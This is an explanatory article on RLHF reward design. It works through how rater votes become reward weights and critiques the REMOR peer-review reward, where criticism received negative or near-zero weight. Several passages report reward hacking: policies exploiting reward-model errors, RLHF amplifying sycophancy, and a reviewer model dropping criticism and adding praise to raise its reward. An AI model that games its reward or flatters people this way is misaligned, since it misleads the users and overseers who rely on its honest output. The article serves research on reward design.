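# Overriding rater preferences with normative constraints in reward design

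## How raters' choices become weights in a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. These people, called raters (much of the literature uses "annotators" or "labelers"), compare outputs and pick the better one. Developers fit a statistical model to those picks. The fitted model gives an output a number, the reward, and further training pushes the AI system to produce outputs with higher rewards. Developers often also have a written guideline for what a good output looks like, and raters' choices can conflict with it. Designers override the raters when, because of the guideline, they make the reward depart from the best fit to the raters' choices.

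Suppose a language model writes peer reviews of scientific papers, and raters who compare two reviews of the same paper tend to vote for the one with less criticism. A reward that fits those votes well will then score the model higher for leaving criticism out, even though reviewing guidelines ask reviewers to find a manuscript's flaws. Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) had a problem of this kind in *REMOR*. Their fit to people's votes on reviews gave some traits of a review negative weights, and they changed the fit. Whether designers should make such a change depends first on what such a weight is.

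### From comparisons to scores

Developers collect comparisons because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, people can say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Some interfaces allow ties, while one early Anthropic scale had eight grades of preference and no tie, but almost everyone reduces the judgments to pairs of one chosen and one rejected output. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

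The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B as

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. If the two scores are equal, each output wins half the time. A has a 73% chance of winning with a one-point lead and an 88% chance with a two-point lead. A's lead is the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

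Fitting means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair, the developer computes a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen output scores well above the rejected one and grows as that margin shrinks or reverses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the loss depends only on differences, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

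The model assumes that, for a given prompt, each output has a single score and that nothing else about the pairing matters. Real raters can violate this assumption. If most of them prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces their votes. Lambert calls Bradley-Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" in *Lecture 2* of the same course. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that when some set of scores can reproduce the choice probabilities, the fit finds them, given enough data and a flexible enough model. When none can, the fit finds the nearest Bradley-Terry model, where "nearest" is an average over pairs, weighted by how often the dataset compares them. So where the assumption fails, the fitted reward depends on which pairs were compared as well as on what raters want, and two developers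 could get different scores from the same raters by showing them different pairs.

### A worked example

A score becomes easier to inspect if it is a weighted sum of features, that is, of measured properties of the output:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃.

Each f is a feature and each w is its fitted weight. The table uses invented numbers for two reviews of one paper and for two possible sets of weights that differ only in the weight on criticism.

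| Feature | Review A | Review B | Weights, version 1 | Weights, version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criticism (share of sentences) | 0.6 | 0.1 | +2 | −2 |
| Suggestions (share of sentences) | 0.3 | 0.2 | +3 | +3 |
| Relevance to the paper (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | +2 | +2 |

With version 1, review A scores 1.2 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 3.1 and review B scores 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.6. The gap is 1.5, so the model predicts that A wins 82% of the time. Version 2 changes only the sign of the first term, which lowers A to −1.2 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 0.7 and B to −0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.2. The model now predicts that A wins only 38% of the time, although A has more suggestions and is more relevant.

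B becomes the favourite only when the weight on criticism falls below −1, because A leads on the other two features by half a point. At −0.5, A still wins 56% of the time, so someone who checked only predicted winners would notice nothing wrong. But during training, any negative weight means a model can raise its reward by deleting critical sentences while keeping everything else the same.

### Reward models with no visible weights

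A reward model is typically a language model rather than a short formula. Its last layer, which would normally predict the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. InstructGPT's reward model had six billion parameters. The new layer does contain a weight vector, which *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, uses as the axis for its analyses. But the vector multiplies internal activations, none of which is labelled "criticism", so a developer who wants to know what weight the model puts on criticism has to estimate it after training.

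One way to estimate the weights is to regress raters' choices on features of the responses. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) automated the search for features in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They trained a sparse autoencoder (a small network that re-expresses its input as a few active items from a longer list) on the difference between numerical representations of the two responses in each pair. It had 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. A language model then described each feature, and a logistic regression estimated how each one related to winning, with response length held constant. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of competing models, refusing the request was associated with a win rate 31 points lower.

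Across seven datasets, these features captured on average 67% of the improvement over chance that an ordinary reward model achieved. That is a lot for four active features per pair, but it leaves a third of the predictable signal unidentified. The weights are also correlations, so a feature can predict votes because it occurs alongside whatever the raters cared about. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a model can learn a feature from the data whether or not that feature caused anyone's choice.

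The choice of features matters as much as the choice of statistics. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) estimated weights on twelve features of the text, using 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had scored from 1 to 100. Seven features were proxies for qualities that participants had rated for importance in a survey, such as factuality and safety. The other five, including length, formatting and refusal language, were not covered by the survey but tracked the scores at least as strongly, so measuring only the first seven would have missed much of what went with a high score. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the general difficulty with the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student cared about small classes and not alphabetical order. A standard Bradley-Terry fit does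 not make this assumption and treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

Another way is to experiment on the reward model itself by editing an output to have more or less of a trait and scoring it again. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose traits that might explain why one response outscored another. For each proposal, they added the trait to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. A proposal passed if the lower score rose and the higher score fell. Even after they trained the language model on the results of such tests, only 38% to 48% of its proposals passed, depending on the models involved, so most of its explanations were wrong or at least incomplete.

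Regression on votes estimates which features correlated with raters' choices, while editing and rescoring estimates which features the reward model responds to. These may differ, because the model may have learned something other than what influenced the raters. A few systems avoid this problem by making their weights visible. The peer-review reward was a weighted sum from the start, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model rebuilt on readable features whose individual weights a developer can adjust.

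### Training against the reward

The model in training is the policy, meaning a distribution over possible responses to each prompt. Training does not simply chase the highest reward. The standard objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the policy responds exactly as the starting model would, and it grows as the policy shifts probability towards responses that the starting model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps gaining reward by exploiting the reward model's errors.

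The objective has an exact solution for an idealised policy that can assign any probabilities to responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its analysis on this solution, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to one. With β at 1, scoring one point above another response multiplies a response's odds against it by about 2.7. With β at 0.5, the factor is about 7.4, so a weak penalty can turn a slight lean among raters into a marked tendency in the model.

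This objective contains no guidelines. If the reward gives criticism no weight, the penalty alone preserves whatever criticism the starting model produced, and if the weight is negative, the penalty only slows the loss of that criticism.

### Raters, users, guideline authors and people affected

The "human preferences" that a fitted reward is said to capture can belong to several different groups, as InstructGPT shows. The raters were about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts, and the contractors could only guess what those customers had meant, without knowing where an answer would be used. Customers and their own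 end users could also want different things. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants people to spend as long as possible on a platform. The model's outputs would also affect people who never used it.

The same division applies to peer review. The raters are whoever votes on pairs of reviews. The users are the authors and editors who ask for a review, the guideline authors are the journals and conferences that publish reviewing standards, and the people affected include every reader who later relies on the paper. An author may well enjoy a gentle review that lets an error reach those readers. A negative weight on criticism is evidence only about the raters. When the raters are also users, as in ChatGPT's side-by-side tests, the weight is evidence about users too, but it still provides little evidence about anyone else.

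How much a rater's vote should count against a guideline also depends on the rater's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles: raters may apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to judge, provide independent evidence about some fact, or hold authority as representatives of the public. Designers can freely overrule raters in the first role, but not in the other two.

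Guidelines shape the data well before any override. OpenAI screened its contractors partly for agreement with the researchers, and gave them detailed instructions. The reward was still the best fit to the choices those contractors made, so neither step was an override in the sense used here. A designer who does want to override has four places to do it:

1. In the labels, the designer changes recorded choices before fitting anything, as Movva and colleagues did when they relabelled harmful examples in the LMArena votes.
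2. In the fitted weights, the designer restricts the values that the fit may return, as Taechoyotin and Acuna did when they required weights to be positive.
3. In the reward formula, the designer trains on a score other than the fitted one, for instance by giving every feature equal weight or by subtracting the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derive.
4. In the training objective, the designer puts a condition on the policy itself, such as the one that Ouyang and colleagues suggest trying: maximise the reward while producing few harmful outputs.

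Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, does not offer all four. It trains the policy on the comparisons without building a separate reward model, so a designer can change only the labels and the objective.

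## The peer-review case: a reward that gave criticism no value

Taechoyotin and Acuna departed from their raters in two of the four places where a designer can, the fitted weights and the reward formula. They wanted to fix the known tendency of AI-written peer reviews to be shallow and overpraise the paper. They started with a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They fine-tuned it on about 1,700 human reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference, and then used reinforcement learning to train two versions, each with a different reward. The first reward used weights fitted to people's votes and produced REMOR-H (for "human-aligned"). The second weighted every feature equally and produced REMOR-U (for "uniform").

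### The nine features

Both rewards are weighted sums of the same nine features. Eight come from *Relationship between journal impact factor and the thoroughness and helpfulness of peer reviews*, for which Severin, Strinzel and colleagues (2023) labelled 2,000 sentences by hand and trained small language models to recognise eight categories of content. Four categories make a review thorough: comments on materials and methods, on presentation and reporting, on results and discussion, and on importance and relevance. The other four make it helpful: suggestions and solutions, examples, praise, and criticism. A sentence counts as criticism if it identifies a problem, and one sentence can belong to several categories. For each category, Taechoyotin and Acuna used the share of the review's sentences that belong to it.

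The ninth feature is METEOR, a measure of textual overlap developed to evaluate machine translation. Here it compares the review with the manuscript as a proxy for relevance. It is an odd proxy, because a review can score well by repeating the manuscript. Taechoyotin and Acuna acknowledge that a perfect score would require an excessively long review.

Severin and colleagues drew their categories partly from existing checklists of review quality, so the assumption that criticism is a merit was built into the features before anyone voted. Criticism was also hard to detect. Its classifier had the lowest F1 score of the eight, a measure that combines false alarms and misses into one number between 0 and 1. The paper's results section gives that score as 0.57, but its methods section gives a range of 0.68 to 0.88 for the same classifiers. None of the nine features measures whether a criticism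 is correct.

### Who voted

The votes came from an earlier project by the same group. *MAMORX* (Taechoyotin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of AI agents that reviews a paper's text, figures and citations, and compares its reviews with those of other AI systems and human reviewers. The group asked 13 graduate students for 140 judgments on reviews of 30 papers, 20 from ACL, a computational linguistics conference, and 10 from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. For each pair of reviews, the students chose the one with higher overall quality or called a tie. They had presumably neither written the papers nor had to decide on them as editors.

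Taechoyotin and Acuna used five-fold cross-validation on 130 samples to test how well a set of weights predicted votes. They fitted the weights to four-fifths of the votes, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every vote had been predicted once. Each round therefore estimated nine weights from about 104 votes.

The votes also covered only a handful of reviewing systems, which differed in many ways at once. MAMORX beat the human reviews most of the time. When Taechoyotin and Acuna later scored the competitors on papers from the same two conferences, 5% of MAMORX's sentences were critical, compared with 16% for human reviewers, and its overlap with the manuscript was higher (0.067 compared with 0.029). Even if the students liked MAMORX for other reasons, a regression on these features could show a preference for overlap and against criticism.

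### Six fits to the same votes

Taechoyotin and Acuna fitted the weights in six ways. The table gives the unadjusted weights from five of them. The sixth, the adapted Bradley-Terry model on rescaled features, also gave criticism a weight of zero.

| Feature | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, cross-validated | Adapted Bradley-Terry | Optimisation | Optimisation, regularised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
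| Criticism | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0.00 | +0.79 | +0.49 |
| Examples | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.27 |
| Importance and relevance | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.20 |
| Materials and methods | +0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Praise | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Presentation and reporting | +0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Results and discussion | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
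| Suggestions and solutions | +0.54 | 0.00 | +0.33 | +0.30 | +0.22 |
| Overlap with manuscript | +1.21 | +0.22 | +19.09 | +2.27 | +1.55 |
| F1 in predicting votes | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Of six fits to the same votes, two gave criticism a negative weight, two gave it zero weight, and two gave it a positive weight. Only overlap had a positive weight in all six.

The negative weight on criticism was also small. If the shares entered the logistic regression on a scale from 0 to 1, then at a weight of −0.20, the difference in criticism between a typical human review and a typical MAMORX review would lower the human review's chance of winning from 50% to about 49.5%. The same regression also gave praise a negative weight, which counts against reading the result as evidence that the students wanted nicer reviews.

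The positive weights are no more reliable. In the appendix, Taechoyotin and Acuna define an optimisation problem in which no weight can be negative and the weights add up to at most one. The weights they report include −0.24 and, without regularisation, add up to about 4, so they did not come from the procedure described.

Taechoyotin and Acuna chose the adapted Bradley-Terry model, which predicted the votes best. Unlike the ordinary model, it treats a tie as a third outcome and does not allow negative weights, so a feature that the votes count against gets a weight of zero. They ruled out negative weights because they considered them "not qualitatively sensible". They gave no other reason at that point and mentioned reviewing guidelines only when discussing the results. The model's better predictions are not evidence that ruling out negative weights was right, since the treatment of ties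 changed too.

### How rescaling changed a sign

After fitting, Taechoyotin and Acuna put every set of weights through a min-max rescaling, which maps the smallest weight to 0 and the largest to 1:

rescaled weight = (w − smallest) / (largest − smallest).

They then multiplied the results by a constant so that the nine weights added up to nine, as in the equal-weights reward. In the plain logistic regression, the smallest weight is −0.74, for examples, and the largest is 1.21, for overlap. Criticism's weight of −0.20 therefore becomes (−0.20 + 0.74) / (1.21 + 0.74) = 0.28. The nine rescaled weights add up to about 3.8, so the last step multiplies them by roughly 2.36, which gives criticism the +0.66 in the published table without any new votes or a sign constraint.

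Adding a constant to every weight changes the model's predictions, whereas adding one to every score does not. Here the constant adds 0.74 to the score for each unit of every feature, which favours reviews with higher feature values overall. Accordingly, the logistic regression's F1 score fell from 0.43 to 0.33. Min-max rescaling never produces a negative weight, so the final reward could not have penalised criticism even without the sign constraint.

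For the adopted fit, the rescaling was harmless. Its smallest weight was already zero, so the step only changed the units and took overlap from 19.09 to 8.74. Taechoyotin and Acuna then added a small amount to every weight, a step known as Laplace smoothing, so that no feature dropped out entirely. The reward that trained REMOR-H had these weights:

- 8.67 on overlap with the manuscript
- 0.16 on suggestions and solutions
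- 0.11 on importance and relevance
- 0.01 on each of the other six features, including criticism

With these weights, a review made up entirely of criticism earns 0.01 more than a review with none, other things equal. Raising the overlap score by 0.0012 adds the same amount. Overlap makes up about four-fifths of the total reward for an average human review.

In their abstract, Taechoyotin and Acuna write that the human-aligned reward "penalizes aspects typically associated with strong reviews". That describes the unconstrained logistic regression, but the reward they trained on almost ignores those aspects. If they had used either of the optimisation fits instead, the "human-aligned" weight on criticism would have been 1.50 or 1.41, higher than the 1.00 it receives under equal weights.

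### What training did

For each paper, the model wrote four reviews, and training made the reviews with above-average rewards more likely. The table shows average scores on about 5,500 ICLR papers. The whole dataset is about that size, so this test appears to include the papers used in training.

| | Human reviews | Fine-tuned starting model | REMOR-U (equal weights) | REMOR-H (fitted weights) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
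| Criticism | 0.212 | 0.231 | 0.310 | 0.169 |
| Praise | 0.129 | 0.263 | 0.605 | 0.333 |
| Examples | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.112 | 0.041 |
| Suggestions and solutions | 0.175 | 0.233 | 0.548 | 0.378 |
| Overlap with manuscript | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| Equal-weights reward | 1.654 | 2.349 | 3.884 | 2.614 |
| Human-aligned reward | 0.285 | 0.276 | 0.470 | 0.670 |

The largest change in criticism came before training with either reward began. The original DeepSeek model scored 0.026 on criticism, and fine-tuning on human reviews raised this to 0.231. But Taechoyotin and Acuna had chosen the tenth of reviews that scored highest on the equal-weights reward, so even REMOR-H, which was trained with the other reward, started from a model that the equal-weights reward had influenced.

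Under the fitted weights, criticism then fell by about 27%, while praise, which had the same weight of 0.01, rose by about 27%. A trait with negligible weight in the reward can evidently rise or fall, depending on what else the model changes to earn its reward. On the second test, with papers from ACL and NeurIPS, REMOR-H was much closer to the human reviewers, at 0.152 against 0.161.

These scores are shares of sentences, so they are hard to interpret when a model's reviews got longer. A 15-sentence review with a criticism score of 0.31 has between four and five critical sentences, and a 30-sentence review with a score of 0.17 has about five. So REMOR-H may have made as many criticisms as REMOR-U and added more text around them.

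Equal weights raised criticism by about a third but more than doubled praise. Human reviewers wrote about five critical sentences for every three with praise, while REMOR-U and REMOR-H both wrote about one for every two. By this ratio, the override did nothing to correct the overpraising that the project set out to fix. REMOR-U's sentences also belonged to nearly four categories each on average, compared with 1.6 for human reviewers. A sentence saying that the paper is well written but its results need a clearer explanation can count as praise, criticism, a suggestion and more. A reward that adds up the categories' shares is higher for such sentences whether or not they are useful.

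### Why Taechoyotin and Acuna preferred equal weights

Taechoyotin and Acuna read reviews from both models and judged REMOR-U's to be better. They found the individual comments similar, but REMOR-H's reviews were too long, redundant and hard to follow as a whole, which they blamed on the heavy weight on overlap. This is a reason to distrust a weight of 8.67 on METEOR. It is weak evidence about the weight on criticism, because the two rewards differ in all nine weights. To test the override on criticism, they would have had to train a third model with the fitted weights, changing only the weight on criticism.

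They concluded that people's preferences do not favour criticism "despite multiple guidelines encouraging this type of feedback", citing a 2014 guide to peer review by Kelly, Sadeghieh and Adeli. They suggest that people perceive criticism as a net negative, citing research on politeness in signed reviews. That may well be true of someone who receives a review or has to sign one, but it fits less well with graduate students comparing reviews of other people's work. The guidelines are a reason to want a reviewer to find the flaws in a paper, which is not the same as wanting a larger share of critical sentences. A review that explains one fatal error at length may score lower than a list of small complaints.

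Taechoyotin and Acuna acknowledge the main weaknesses, a small sample of votes and an evaluation that used a constructed reward rather than human judges, and they call for a blinded evaluation by experts. The claim that both models earn more than twice the reward of human reviews is therefore weaker than it sounds. Each model scores highest on the reward that trained it, as one would expect. Avoiding this problem requires people to judge the content of the reviews. CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study* had 45 scientists do this for other systems, judging individual points from AI and human reviews of papers in Nature-family journals for correctness, significance and evidence.

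### The follow-up

In their later system, *REM-CTX*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026) kept equal weights and dropped the fitted ones. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with the same nine features and classifiers. They also gave it descriptions of each paper's figures and an assessment of the paper's novelty, and added two rewards for comments consistent with this material. They called equal weights a simplifying choice that might not be the best one, and left other weightings to future work. They did not appeal to guidelines to justify the choice.

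Criticism had a full positive weight this time, yet it was the only feature whose score fell during training. Most of the others, including praise, rose, as did the reward for agreeing with the novelty assessment. Taechoyotin and Acuna infer that the model gave up criticism to gain on the other features, and they suggest grouping features in future rewards. Their curves are standardised, so they show the direction of the fall but not its size. Even so, the result suggests that correcting the sign of a trait's weight may not be enough to protect the trait, because a model can still increase its total reward by giving up some of it for larger gains elsewhere.

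## What a negative weight can mean

Taechoyotin and Acuna suggested that people see criticism as a net negative, but a fit might give criticism a negative weight for other reasons. The weight may be due to chance, or to another trait that tends to accompany criticism. The feature may not measure the kind of criticism that guidelines ask for. The raters may have answered a different question from the one the guideline answers. If they did vote against the criticism itself, they may have disliked criticism as such, or judged correctly that these particular criticisms were bad.

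Economists call a coefficient that contradicts their theory a "wrong sign". *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* (Kennedy, 2005) collects 40 examples of how such signs and related errors arise, and proposes treating the sign as a test of the whole model. If the sign is significantly wrong, there is a problem with the theory, the data, the estimation or the interpretation. Kennedy also warns against reworking a model until the expected sign appears. In one example, bad weather seemed to raise share prices under one definition and lower them under another. A designer who keeps refitting a reward model until criticism gets a positive weight is applying the guideline while appearing to follow the raters.

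### Sampling error

A weight is a sampling error if the raters have no aversion to criticism and another batch of votes could just as easily have produced a positive weight. The size of this error can be estimated with a short calculation. With a single feature, the Bradley-Terry model gives the first review a winning chance of p = σ(wd), where w is the weight and d is the difference in the feature between the two reviews. Each vote contributes p(1 − p)d² of information about w. At even odds, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so n votes contribute ns²/4, where s is the standard deviation of the differences, measured around zero. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true weight, is one over the square root of that:

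standard error ≈ 2 / (s√n) = 0.175 / s, for n = 130.

Criticism is measured as a share of a review's sentences, so the difference between two reviews lies between −1 and 1, and s cannot exceed 1. The standard error is therefore at least 0.175, and the 95% interval around the published weight of −0.20 spans at least −0.54 to +0.14. The standard error would be that small only if every pair compared a review made up entirely of criticism with one that had none. The average gap between MAMORX and the human reviewers was 0.11, so an s of 0.15 is more realistic. That gives a standard error of 1.17 and an interval from −2.5 to +2.1.

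Different units would not change the conclusion. If Taechoyotin and Acuna had first rescaled the reviews' shares to have a standard deviation of one, s would be about 1.4 and the weight would be 1.6 standard errors from zero, still short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the regression estimated eight other weights from the same votes, and because the votes were not independent, since only 13 students cast them.

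To test for sampling error, a designer can refit the model many times on randomly resampled students or papers and count how often the weight's sign changes. Collecting more votes also helps, but with an s of 0.15, it would take about 17,000 votes to have even a 50% chance of distinguishing a weight of −0.20 from zero. Choosing pairs that differ more in criticism reduces the number of votes needed, since doubling s has the same effect as quadrupling the votes.

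There are too few votes to tell whether the students disliked criticism. A weight of −2 is also inside the realistic interval, and it would lower a review's chance of winning to 43% if its share of critical sentences were 0.15 higher than its rival's.

### Confounding with another feature

Confounding occurs when the weight on one feature includes the effect of another feature that varies with it. Suppose raters compare 120 pairs of reviews, and one review in each pair is more critical. In 100 of the pairs, the more critical review is also ruder. In the other 20, the two reviews are equally polite.

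| Pairs | Number | Wins for the more critical review | Log-odds of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally polite | 20 | 14 (70%) | +0.85 |
| More critical review is ruder | 100 | 30 (30%) | −0.85 |
| All pairs | 120 | 44 (37%) | −0.55 |

A fit that includes only criticism gives it a weight of −0.55. A fit that also includes rudeness gives criticism +0.85 and rudeness −1.69. These raters like criticism, but they dislike rudeness more, and the two usually come together.

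The same thing happens in ordinary linear regression. In an example from *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016), a variable has a slope of +0.5 on its own and −0.167 once the regression includes a second variable. The second variable has a correlation of 0.8 with the first and 0.7 with the outcome. The sign flips because the product of those two correlations, 0.56, is larger than 0.5. Kennedy gives a real case in which women who smoked were more likely than non-smokers to be alive 20 years later. The smokers were mostly younger, and adding age to the regression explained the result.

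Franses and Heij (2002), in *Estimated Parameters Do Not Get the "Wrong Sign" Due To Collinearity*, trace wrong signs to correlations between included and omitted variables. They showed that a common response, blaming correlations among the features already in the model and dropping one of them, is not a valid remedy. They conclude that researchers should question their choice of model before they question the data. Correlated features do make each weight less precise, so they can produce a wrong sign by chance, but dropping a relevant feature adds confounding to this sampling error.

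Adding features also has a drawback, because it changes what the weight means. Kennedy describes a regression of house prices in which a family room had a negative coefficient. The regression held total floor area constant, so the coefficient measured the effect of having a family room and less space elsewhere. The peer-review regression similarly held suggestions, examples and overlap with the manuscript constant, so its weight on criticism applies to more criticism without more suggestions or examples. Someone could dislike that and still prefer reviews that point out a problem and explain how to fix it.

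Designers can only control for confounders that were recorded. Economists often estimate how strong omitted variables would need to be, relative to the included ones, to explain a result away. Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, found that one widely used measure of this strength can be misleading. In a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, omitted variables would have to be 32 times as strong as the included ones for the true effect to be exactly zero, but the effect could be negative if they were only 0.59 times as strong. This can happen because a given strength can be compatible with several values of the effect, which may include negative values without including zero. A designer who uses this measure should ask how strong omitted variables would need to be to reverse a weight's sign, which may be much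 less than the strength needed to make it zero.

Experiments avoid the need to list every confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each pair of responses as a treatment given to a rater, and ask when the rater's choices reveal cause and effect. Confounding can arise when users judge answers to their own prompts. Medical experts, for instance, may ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. Assigning prompts at random breaks the link between what raters ask about and what they like. Traits may also never occur separately. If every critical review in a dataset is also rude, no analysis of the votes can separate the effect of criticism from that of rudeness, and designers have to create polite critical reviews.

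A language model can rewrite a text to change one trait, but it tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. To measure how a reward model responds to sentiment, they have a language model turn a positive text negative and then turn the result positive again. They compare the reward model's scores for the two rewrites and ignore the original. If the language model corrects typos whenever it rewrites, it corrects them in both texts, so the difference in scores is unaffected. They prove that the method gives the right answer on average if stray edits do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward adds to that of the trait.

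Reber and colleagues tested reward models, but a designer could show the same pairs of rewrites to raters. For criticism, however, the assumption about direction is doubtful, because a language model can remove a criticism by deleting it but has to find or invent a flaw in the paper to add one. Raters who reject the more critical rewrite may be rejecting an invented flaw.

### A feature that measures the wrong thing

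Sometimes the raters' choices and the statistics are both fine, but the feature does not measure what its name suggests. The peer-review feature counts sentences that identify a problem, whether or not the problem exists. Suppose raters value correct criticism at +2 and incorrect criticism at −3, and a proportion q of critical sentences are correct. An average critical sentence is then worth

2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3,

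which is negative whenever fewer than 60% of criticisms are correct. A regression on the total share of criticism would report something close to this average, and a designer could wrongly conclude that raters dislike all criticism.

Errors in detecting the trait can also distort the weight. Random classifier mistakes usually just pull it towards zero, but Kennedy points out that errors related to the true value of a variable can be large enough to change a sign. A classifier that catches "this proof is wrong" but misses "the authors may wish to revisit the proof" would mostly be measuring bluntness. The peer-review reward could plausibly have this problem, because its classifier for criticism is weak. A simpler error is a reversed scale, as in Kennedy's example of a consumer confidence measure on which low numbers meant high confidence.

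To test the feature, experts can mark a sample of the critical sentences as correct or incorrect and as important or trivial, without seeing how anyone voted. The designer then replaces the single count with a separate count for each kind of criticism and fits the same votes again. If criticism that is both correct and important gets a positive weight, the original feature was at fault. The designer can detect the other problem by checking whether the classifier misses a larger share of the polite criticisms than of the blunt ones.

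### Raters who answered a different question

A guideline for reviewers sets out what a review should do, but the students in the peer-review study judged overall quality. Someone can believe that reviewers ought to look for flaws and still pick the more readable review as the better one overall.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two purposes for collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, raters are encouraged to express their own views, as in a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one view that the dataset's creators have set out in guidelines. Descriptive data can show what different people believe, but it is a poor basis for training a model to apply a single standard. If the creators do not choose between the two, the data serves neither purpose well.

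To illustrate the difference, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
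| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Without the detailed guidelines, the wording of the question made little difference. People given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people giving their personal opinions, and both groups were split over mostly the same posts. So telling raters to "judge by reviewing standards" probably wouldn't be enough to get them to apply a particular guideline. Agreement also doesn't prove that a guideline is good, since people can consistently apply a bad rule.

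Asking raters only whether a review has certain traits, then applying the guideline to their answers, may not solve this problem. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that this method gives different results from asking people directly whether something breaks the rule. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, rules about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of participants said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group saw the rule and said whether the item violated it. Each of the four sets had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group judged each item.

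People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly, although both methods should logically give the same answer. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. For meals, the two groups differed significantly on 38% of items, and on 63% of the items that people disagreed on most. Telling the first group what the judgments were about, for instance that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome", did not remove the difference. One explanation Balagopalan and colleagues offer is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone.

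Models trained on the factual answers also predicted too many violations, and the loss of accuracy was comparable to corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. The rules were simple and invented, and the participants came from a single crowdsourcing site, so raters of peer reviews might not be lenient in the same way. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a reward built from sentence categories matches how people would judge the whole review if they applied the reviewing guideline to it.

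Balagopalan and colleagues also argue that the prescriptive labels of Röttger and colleagues are still factual in their sense, because people decide whether a post is hate speech, not whether it breaks a platform's rules. A designer can therefore ask raters at least three questions: which review they prefer, which traits a review has, and whether it meets the guideline. To test whether the choice of question affects the weights, the designer can randomly assign each rater one of these questions and compare the resulting weights on the same pairs. If criticism has a negative weight when raters give their overall preference and a positive one when they apply the guideline, the difference in sign is due to the question.

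### A real dislike of criticism

Raters dislike criticism itself if they would choose less of it even when it is correct, polite and relevant, and the reviews are otherwise the same. An author who wants reassurance might have this preference, as might a reader who finds negative reviews unpleasant. Kennedy allows for this kind of outcome, advising researchers who investigate a wrong sign and find no error to try to publish the result, because the theory may be wrong.

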